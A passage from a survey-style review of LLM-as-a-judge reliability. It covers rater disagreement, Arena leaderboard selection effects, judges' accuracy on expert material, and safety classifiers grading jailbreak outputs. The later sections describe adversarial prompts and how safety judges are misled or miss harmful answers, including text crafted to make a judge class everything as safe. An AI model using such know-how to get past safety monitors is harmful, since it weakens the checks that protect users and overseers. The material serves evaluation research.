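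Model judges' verdicts mostly don't reflect these disagreements between people. With a standard prompt, a judge named a winner on 74% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the pairs where people agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% for disputed pairs and 65% for pairs where people agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call the disputed pairs ties.

The judge also tended to favor compliance over refusal. When people disagreed about whether complying with a request or refusing it was better, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge, 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts involved this kind of conflict, and the judge scored the compliant answer higher every time. A developer whose model refuses some requests as a matter of policy would therefore get lower scores, although many people might approve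 of the refusals.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would be fairer to models with different policies, but it would also discard evidence about when people want a model to refuse. They also propose a reward model that predicts both the average of people's scores and how widely they will spread. The best versions scored 0.62 and 0.65 on the two datasets at identifying disputed pairs, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Ordinary reward models scored below 0.5. Developers can therefore detect some disputes in advance, but not reliably.

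### When one person accepts several ratings

A single rater may also find more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making raters choose only one can lead a developer to pick the wrong LLM judge.

Suppose people must label two comments as toxic or not, and those who find both labels reasonable choose "toxic" one time in five.

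| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Comment 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

People's forced choices are the same for both comments, but most people accept "toxic" as a reasonable label for the first and reject it for the second. Suppose one judge also rates both labels as reasonable for the first comment but picks "toxic" when forced to choose, while a second judge rejects "toxic" outright. Only the second judge matches the majority label, so the usual test scores it higher, even though its ratings reflect people's views less accurately.

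Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people and model judges to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes chose a judge that performed worse than the one their method chose, by up to 31%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they also describe a simpler fix. They add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. The same version notes that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness as the usual method, because it corrects a judge towards single human ratings that it treats as true.

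### Predicting one person at a time

If people differ, a developer could try to predict each person's judgments instead of a consensus. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained raters and 4,200 judgments, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Raters could prefer either answer or remain neutral. A model received one to eight of a rater's earlier judgments, then predicted that rater's verdict on new comparisons.

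In some versions, the model's input also included the rater's explanation, recorded after the task while the rater watched a replay, or a log of how the rater moved through the interface. The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge given no information about the rater. Explanations helped most. Interface logs were easier to collect but often made predictions worse.

Some people were much harder to predict than others, particularly those who often disagreed with the consensus. A consensus judge also represents these people worst, so the method works least well for those who most need it. People who often chose "neutral" were also harder to predict, most clearly on helpfulness, and those who chose it often on one task tended to do the same on the other. This suggests that at least some differences between raters are stable, although choosing "neutral" is a habit of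 answering rather than a view about what makes an answer good.

A person's own inconsistency also limits such predictions, much as disagreement between people limits how often a judge can match their votes on MT-Bench.

### What crowd votes reward

Another problem with public leaderboards is that developers can influence which models the crowd sees. This matters because people now use Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, as Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

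*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Arena votes and found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

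Arena, then called LMArena, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins of the two scores overlapped. With margins of about 21 points either way, two entries of the same model would typically differ by about 12 points. But the objection was that a company could publish the luckier score, and how serious that is depends on how many points the company could gain by doing so.

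Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree widely about the gain from testing multiple versions. In one passage, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the larger estimates mix luck with real differences between versions.

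A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average. An 11-point advantage means winning only 51.6% of votes against an equally good model, but it could still change the order of close competitors.

Real differences between versions may matter more. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. That is reasonable if voters reward what users need and the company releases the version it tested. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, which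 puzzled users who found it no better than models ranked below it. Meta may have entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". The episode suggests a company can gain votes through style, but it doesn't show how many.

Access to votes and prompts may give companies another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that people would have voted differently.

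Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the study that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, which is a stronger claim than the study's own. The study found selective publication and unequal access to data, but didn't test whether voters had been persuaded of anything false.

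For developers that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but a model whose style voters like will keep its advantage.

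## Does agreement hold on hard questions and unfamiliar material?

Most of the people who voted on Arena or rated MT-Bench answers could understand what they were reading, and strong model judges still do well on such material. For *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve a group of people, three annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol checked 180 answers against lists of criteria. The model agreed with the annotators' majority on 89.3% of the judgments, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.8% on average.

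Developers now also use model judges on accounting problems, legal work and difficult physics. Supporters of replacing human raters expect the judges to keep agreeing with people on this material, since the newest models know more about most of these subjects than a typical rater does. Critics suspect that the judges agreed with people on everyday questions because a judge can answer those itself.

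### When the judge can't find the answer

A judge can check an answer by solving the problem itself or by looking for a mistake in the steps. If it can do neither, it has to rely on how the answer reads, such as whether it has a confident tone, a tidy layout or a familiar form. These cues can help it spot a weak model's wrong answers, which often ramble or contradict themselves, but they don't help when a strong model's wrong answer reads as well as a right one.

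People have the same problem. A crowd worker with a few minutes to compare two proofs will probably go by appearance, so a rater and a model judge may agree only because both fell for the same polished mistake. For this reason, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from answer keys and program tests instead of votes.

The researchers started with college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both came from the same model, so the two answers differed little in style. Of the 350 pairs, 154 tested knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding.

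With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 50.9% of pairs. When prompted to write its own solution first, it reached 56.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3%. Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's result to random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if it picked a different answer the second time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore score 25%, while one that consistently followed a cue unrelated to correctness would score about 50%.

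Newer models have since scored higher on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached 80.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96% in the 2026 test by Norman and colleagues. But JudgeBench's pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models judge answers to questions that are hard for a 2026 model. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A set built the same way from a current model's answers would presumably be hard for that model too.

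Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions directly. Overall, judging was about as hard as solving:

| Model | Solved, all questions | Judged correctly, all pairs | Solved, coding | Judged correctly, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
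| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

In maths, judging was easier than solving for all four models. In coding it was harder, so a model that can write a working program may still miss the bug in someone else's. GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023, when it could add up the prices of three books on its own but not after reading two wrong totals.

Small reward models seem to be an exception to the rule that a judge must be able to solve the problem. One with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, against 40.9% for the chat model it was built from. Part of that gain comes from the scoring rule, because a reward model scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't change with the order of the answers. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

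### What a correct reference changes

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a judge's agreement with experts depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The company has paid $3,000 by the end of the year, but the correct expense for its nine months of use is $7,875. An answer of $3,000 could look sensible to a judge that doesn't know the accounting rule.

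The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts, split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

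| Judge | Knew the answer, no reference | Knew the answer, human reference | Didn't know, no reference | Didn't know, its own answer as reference | Didn't know, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
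| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. A correct reference answer restored most of the agreement, so the drop came mainly from not knowing the answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade. Having the judges write out their own answers first didn't help when those answers were wrong, and it made most judges worse.

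A judge's overall agreement therefore depends on the mix of questions, so a high figure on one benchmark may not apply to another. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.78 and 0.30 correspond to about 89% agreement with experts on questions it can answer correctly and 65% on those it can't. It would agree with experts about 88% of the time on a benchmark where it can answer 95% of the questions, but only about 72% of the time where it can answer 30%.

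A model's answer that people have checked may be nearly as good a reference as one a person writes from scratch. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with a checked GPT-4o answer, and the margins of error overlap. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Someone does have to check the model's answer. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference solutions that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

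The annotators and the judges graded with the same human references, which may have raised their agreement a little. If a reference was too narrow, both would have rejected a valid alternative. The judges are also old, and a current model would know the answers to more of the questions. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, the best judge had a reference and reached a kappa of 0.746 with human raters, but a plain prompt without one did about as well. That would make sense if newer models already know most of the material.

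Even with a correct reference answer, a judge still has to decide how much credit an incomplete answer deserves. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B students' short science answers, along with a reference answer and a marking guide. The model matched the human grades 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, but only 57% of the time when choosing among five categories. Kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

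Deng and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each answer and tried leaving the less consistent cases to people. With five categories, the strictest cut-off they tried left nearly half the answers to people, yet accuracy on the rest rose only from 59% to 64%. A judge can make the same mistake all ten times, so sending only its inconsistent verdicts to people would miss many of its errors.

### High agreement and missed faults

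Some judging tasks consist mostly of easy items with a few problems among them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied one in which models check the items of a grammar test. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, and the test's designers have marked one as acceptable. A language model taking the test passes an item if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the designers, so someone has to check the labels.

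The researchers used 348 pairs of English sentences, each of which about 20 people had already judged. For 19 pairs, or 5.5%, no more than half the people chose the sentence the designers intended. One of these pairs contrasts "James is pleasant to flee from" with "James is apt to flee from". The designers intended the first, but people split evenly.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked all the pairs in two ways. In one, they chose the more natural sentence, as people had done. In the other, they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Tang and Qu compared the models with one, three or five people drawn at random from the original raters, and scored both the models and these people against the remaining raters.

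| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Share of unsupported pairs found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
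| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

When choosing between sentences, all three models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the 19 pairs whose labels people didn't support, or roughly two to four pairs, while one person found about nine. Gemini would be the best checker in the table if ranked by agreement alone, but it found the fewest of these pairs.

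This can happen because almost all the labels are fine. A checker that approved every pair without reading it would agree with the majority on 329 of the 348, or 94.5%, and find no problems. When problems are this rare, agreement mostly measures how seldom a checker objects. Anyone who uses a judge to find rare problems, such as fabricated citations or safety violations, needs to know what share of them the judge catches.

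One person is not a very good checker either, since about five in six of a single person's flags were wrong. Someone who flags more pairs will also find more of the bad ones, so Tang and Qu also used the F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of flags that were right. One person scored 0.24, and the models that chose between sentences scored 0.15 to 0.22. Gemini's ratings scored 0.25, and three people scored 0.33. With only 19 unsupported pairs, the gap between Gemini and three people could be chance.

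The 19 pairs aren't necessarily faulty. In the James example people were evenly divided, and Tang and Qu warn that dialect or the wording of the task may explain some of the splits. If half of all speakers reject a label, a randomly chosen speaker will reject it about half the time, which is close to the 47% in the table. The models' low figure may mean that they predict the textbook answer better than they predict how speakers divide over it, which is still a failure if they are meant to stand in for native speakers. The prompts also asked for a first impression, and a model that reasoned first might do better.

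### Checking French and Dutch

Tang and Qu repeated the test on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. When choosing between sentences, the models found 38% to 46% of the unsupported pairs, which was more than in English but less than the 50% found by one person. Their agreement was lower than in English, at 90% to 92%, and no longer matched the 93% of a five-person panel.

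More importantly, the good pairs that Gemini rejected were harder for other models, so deleting every pair a model flags may do more than a little harm. The researchers tested ten small open models on the English and French pairs that most people supported, using Gemini's ratings as the filter, as they had decided in advance. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. Every model scored lower on the flagged pairs, whichever way the researchers checked.

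One French pair of sentences describes a painter's use of oils, acrylics and watercolours. Eleven of the 12 speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums", but only two of the ten models under test did. All the model checkers flagged the pair. Deleting it would remove an item that people find easy and most of the models get wrong.

Overall, deleting the pairs Gemini flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. On the French test, Gemini removed 426 pairs, but only 85 were among the 112 that people didn't support. Every model scored higher on this version than on the one filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the models under test share preferences because they learned from similar text, but they didn't test this explanation.

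Items that people dispute are often hard for models too. Pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder than the rest, and those flagged by three people were 21.7 points harder, about the same as for Gemini's ratings. So the 18.9 points are not all due to blind spots that models share. The filter distorted the ten models' scores but hardly changed their ranking.

The researchers fixed the whole procedure before looking at any Dutch results, then ran it on 756 pairs. Good pairs that Gemini flagged were again harder, by 13.4 points, and deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion. This time, the versions filtered by people and by Gemini gave almost identical scores. Flagged items have now proved harder for models in three languages, but the evidence that filtering by a model inflates scores more than filtering by people comes from the French test.

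### Expert work

Professional work combines these difficulties, because a grader needs specialist knowledge and experts often disagree. *GDPval* tested its automated grader on work from 44 occupations, where tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The grader's agreement with experts was about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. Both agreement rates count it as half an agreement when one verdict is a tie and the other a win, so they would be lower if only identical verdicts counted.

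The grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with experts less when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models. Difficulty may explain part of this, since experts also agreed with each other less about stronger models, whose work is closer to a professional's. But the grader came closest to the human level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests self-preference as well. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it couldn't run the necessary software.

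A single expert's verdict is not very reliable on such work either. When OpenAI showed other experts a sample of tasks on which an expert had judged GPT-5's work worse than a professional's, they rated GPT-5's work better 23% of the time.

For *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three PhD students with industry experience whether 43 recommendations for improving websites were useful. GPT-5.4 at first approved too many, and its agreement with the human majority was low, at a kappa of 0.40. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised kappa to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

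Chowdhury and colleagues compare these figures with a kappa of 0.72 between the human experts, but the experts reached that level only after discussing their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.38 when they rated independently. The judge therefore looks clearly worse than an expert by the first figure and better by the second. A fairer test would compare each expert's first verdict with the final consensus, as the judge's was, and use far more than 43 items.

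*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a clearer failure in law, where a language model's grades differed substantially from human assessments. It graded three other models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Those three scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

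### When the human key is wrong

So far, a disagreement between a judge and an expert has counted against the judge. As models improve, the judge will more often be right when the two disagree.

In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the 2025 International Physics Olympiad problems and official solutions before testing a model on them. Gemini found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and had not seen reported elsewhere. They still concluded that a domain expert needs to oversee such evaluations.

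As with the search results, a judge is marked wrong whenever it is right and the human key is wrong. Errors in the key also weaken the remedy that Krumdick and colleagues recommend, because a judge given a wrong reference will often mark correct answers as wrong. In a few cases their judges detected the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly, but usually they didn't.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows how to resolve such disputes. Physicists with expertise in the relevant subfield first checked the question and the reference solution, and recorded a benchmark error if the question made no sense or the solution was wrong. Otherwise, they checked the model's answer to determine whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. After this regrading, the leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated.

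The method works well in physics because experts can check a derivation regardless of who wrote it. It is harder to apply to a legal draft or a marketing plan, where nobody can prove which side is right. Rechecking only the answers that a grader marked wrong also risks bias, because scores can only go up if nobody looks for wrong answers that matched a wrong key.

### Samples that keep up with the models

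Experts can test whether a judge is good enough for hard material in a particular field by labeling a sample themselves. They would need to label the items before seeing the judge's verdicts, then review the disagreements along with a random selection of the agreements. The judge should also answer the questions itself, so that the developer can report its agreement with the experts separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

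A random sample may contain too few rare faults to measure precisely how often a judge detects them. If 5% of items are faulty, 400 random items contain only about 20 faults. If a judge finds three of them, its estimated detection rate is 15%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. A developer can get a more precise estimate by having experts review more of the suspicious items, such as those flagged by any of several models, plus a random share of the rest. The random share lets experts find faults that all the models miss.

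Such a sample goes out of date. On JudgeBench, the best score rose from the mid-seventies to 96% in about two years, and a judge that can grade last year's answers may not notice the subtler mistakes in this year's. Dorner and colleagues showed that when a new model is at least as accurate as its judge, using the judge can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Developers will therefore have to pay for new expert labels when they can least rely on the judge, though experts can work faster by checking reference solutions that a model has drafted.

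## Does agreement hold on adversarial prompts?

Before releasing a model, developers usually try to make it give harmful answers. They write adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out answers the model should refuse, and report the share that succeed as the attack success rate. One round of testing can produce many thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so a model judge normally decides which ones are harmful.

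Here the judge classifies a single answer as harmful or harmless, rather than choosing the better of two. Judges built for this tend to agree well with people in their developers' tests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on outputs from adversarial prompts and found them little better than chance, an important result, but narrower than the title suggests.

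### How the outputs differ

Schwinn and colleagues blame three kinds of distribution shift, including attack shift, in which the adversarial prompt distorts the answer so that it no longer looks like the harmful answers the judge learned from. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that even minor changes to outputs could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points, although the changes left the outputs exactly as safe or unsafe as before. Text written to mislead the judge itself can, in the worst case, make it class every output as safe.

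Model shift arises because each model has its own way of writing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of answering safely. Two judges often labeled its safe answers harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

Data shift concerns the subject of the request. Explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges did better on violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, where a harmful answer may contain no alarming words. A judge may also be unfamiliar with a term in the prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges prompts with slang and events from after July 2024. Adding a short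 explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by about 0.06 on average.

### The audit

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests. They tested four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B) on these requests using five attack methods, the simplest of which was to ask directly.

People then rated outputs on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Outputs rated 3 or more counted as harmful, even if their instructions would not have worked, because the raters were judging whether the model had complied. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers to rate another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although one passage gives the total as 6,442. They rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful.

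By this standard, 1,437 outputs (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper mistakenly swaps the two percentages.

The researchers tested four specialised safety judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier) on 2,746 outputs. They selected the outputs so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would score 50%. Many of the judges' scores were close to 50%, and they varied with the model being graded. When the models were asked directly, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

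A judge can rank outputs well and still classify them badly if its threshold for harm is in the wrong place. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold could not have made it a good judge.

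Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they made the same mistakes. On some requests they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs were right on only 17% to 30% of those that the other three all got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have been as accurate on those outputs as they were overall.

The judges also failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, at least three would be wrong on about 24% of outputs. In the audit, at least three were wrong on 971 outputs, or 35% of the balanced set. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

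### What the selection did to the result

Human raters saw only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the outputs because most attacks fail, and they would otherwise have spent their budget paying people to read thousands of plain refusals, on which judges and people agree. But those refusals also account for most of the judges' accuracy.

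StrongREJECT flagged all 2,746 outputs in the balanced set as harmful, and half of those flags were wrong. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would therefore score exactly 50% on the set, however accurate it was on the outputs StrongREJECT cleared. The four real judges probably share many of StrongREJECT's verdicts, which would pull their scores towards 50% as well. Their near-chance accuracy therefore measures how well they separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its incorrect ones. It is weak evidence of their accuracy on everything an attack produces, and it doesn't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

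The same HarmBench classifier did far better on outputs that no judge had selected. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested it on 400 human-labelled outputs from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in response to adversarial prompts, and it classified 88.3% correctly. The classifier is a version of Llama 2, so these models' style may have suited it, and the gap between the two studies could come partly from model shift as well as from the selection.

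Mu also used 330 outputs from which the refusals had been removed. The best method on this set, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the output answers each. With Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 model, as the scorer, JADES was right on 95.2% of the outputs. Removing the easy refusals alone therefore does not reduce a good judge to guessing.

The audit does show that a flag can be poor evidence of harm, since 78% of the flagged outputs that people read were harmless. That figure isn't StrongREJECT's error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the mix of models and attacks, but attack success rates are calculated from flags like these.

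### Few harmful outputs and many false alarms

A judge can be very accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose an attack yields 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. A judge catches 180 of these and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. It is right on 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 outputs, or 95%. But only 180 of its 670 flags are right, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 27%.

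If people had labelled only those 670 outputs, they would have found 27% of them harmful, not far from the 22% in the audit.

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are harmful. Throughout the table, the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Success rate by the judge's count |
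|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 27% | 6.7% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 22% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 47.5% |

The judge's estimate of the success rate is more than three times the actual rate for a weak attack and slightly below it for a strong one. This makes the judge a poor tool for showing that a defence works, because as the defence improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the attacks the judge counts as successful.

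Real base rates of unsafe answers cover most of this range. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put Chinese requests to four recent models and found that 1% to 3% of the answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% of the answers to adversarial versions. They then ran seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 of the adversarial answers. Six of the seven were right 80% to 84% of the time, but calling every answer safe would have been right 80% of the time. WildGuard was 82% accurate and missed 77% of the unsafe answers. YuFeng-XGuard missed the fewest, at 36%, but 44% of the answers it flagged were safe.

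The reference labels in that study came mostly from frontier models, with experts checking a sample, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Mu's results show the same effect with human labels. On the 330 outputs without refusals, the prompted judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate with a precision of 64.7%, which corresponds to 55 correct flags, 30 false alarms and 18 misses.

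False alarms distort results more when a test collects many answers to each request and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 50 harmless answers to one request have a 92% chance of producing at least one flag, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could appear to fail on almost every request. Real errors on the same request aren't independent, so the measured failure rate would usually be inflated less than this, but the inflation still grows with the number of answers.

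### Frontier models as judges

The audit left out proprietary models because they change without notice, which makes a study hard to repeat, and because sending them harmful material often got the researchers' accounts suspended. The results from its four judges therefore don't show what a frontier model can do.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports much better agreement for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model graded answers to harmful requests worded in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two, and a person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing its verdicts. The model and the person agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer gave useful harmful content. However, the sample is small, only one person labelled it, and rewording a request is probably a milder test than the attacks in the audit.

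In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compared small and large judges by having each sort the same 1,800 answers, 900 from each of two models, into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The table shows the share that each judge classed as harmful compliance. The human figures are estimates from samples of 99 and 89 answers.

| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B's answers | Gemma 3 12B's answers |
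|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference judge, on 78% of Gemma 3's 900 answers. Most of the answers were refusals, and both judges recognised those. But Gemini classed 128 answers as harmful, while Llama classed none as harmful and labelled those 128 as evasions or refusals.

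The larger judges come much closer to people. After weighting, the two human samples are about as informative as 59 and 33 randomly sampled answers, so their margins of error are roughly 11 and 15 points. Claude Opus 5 falls within both margins. But even without the three small judges, the highest rate a judge reported was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest in each of the four sets of answers that Bin Safi collected.

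Every judge in the table reported less harm than people did, whereas the audit found many false alarms. These results are compatible because the audit's labels covered only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, where the only possible mistake is a false alarm, while Bin Safi's judges read every output.

A frontier judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models on all 400 HarmBench requests with 12 versions of the judging prompt. The share of answers it judged harmful varied by up to 24 percentage points, and by up to 20 even among rewordings that kept the same structure and framing. The effect was largest for copyright, at almost 40 points, and absent for harassment, which suggests that wording matters most where people would also disagree about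 what counts as harm. The ranking of the six models changed much less, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89.

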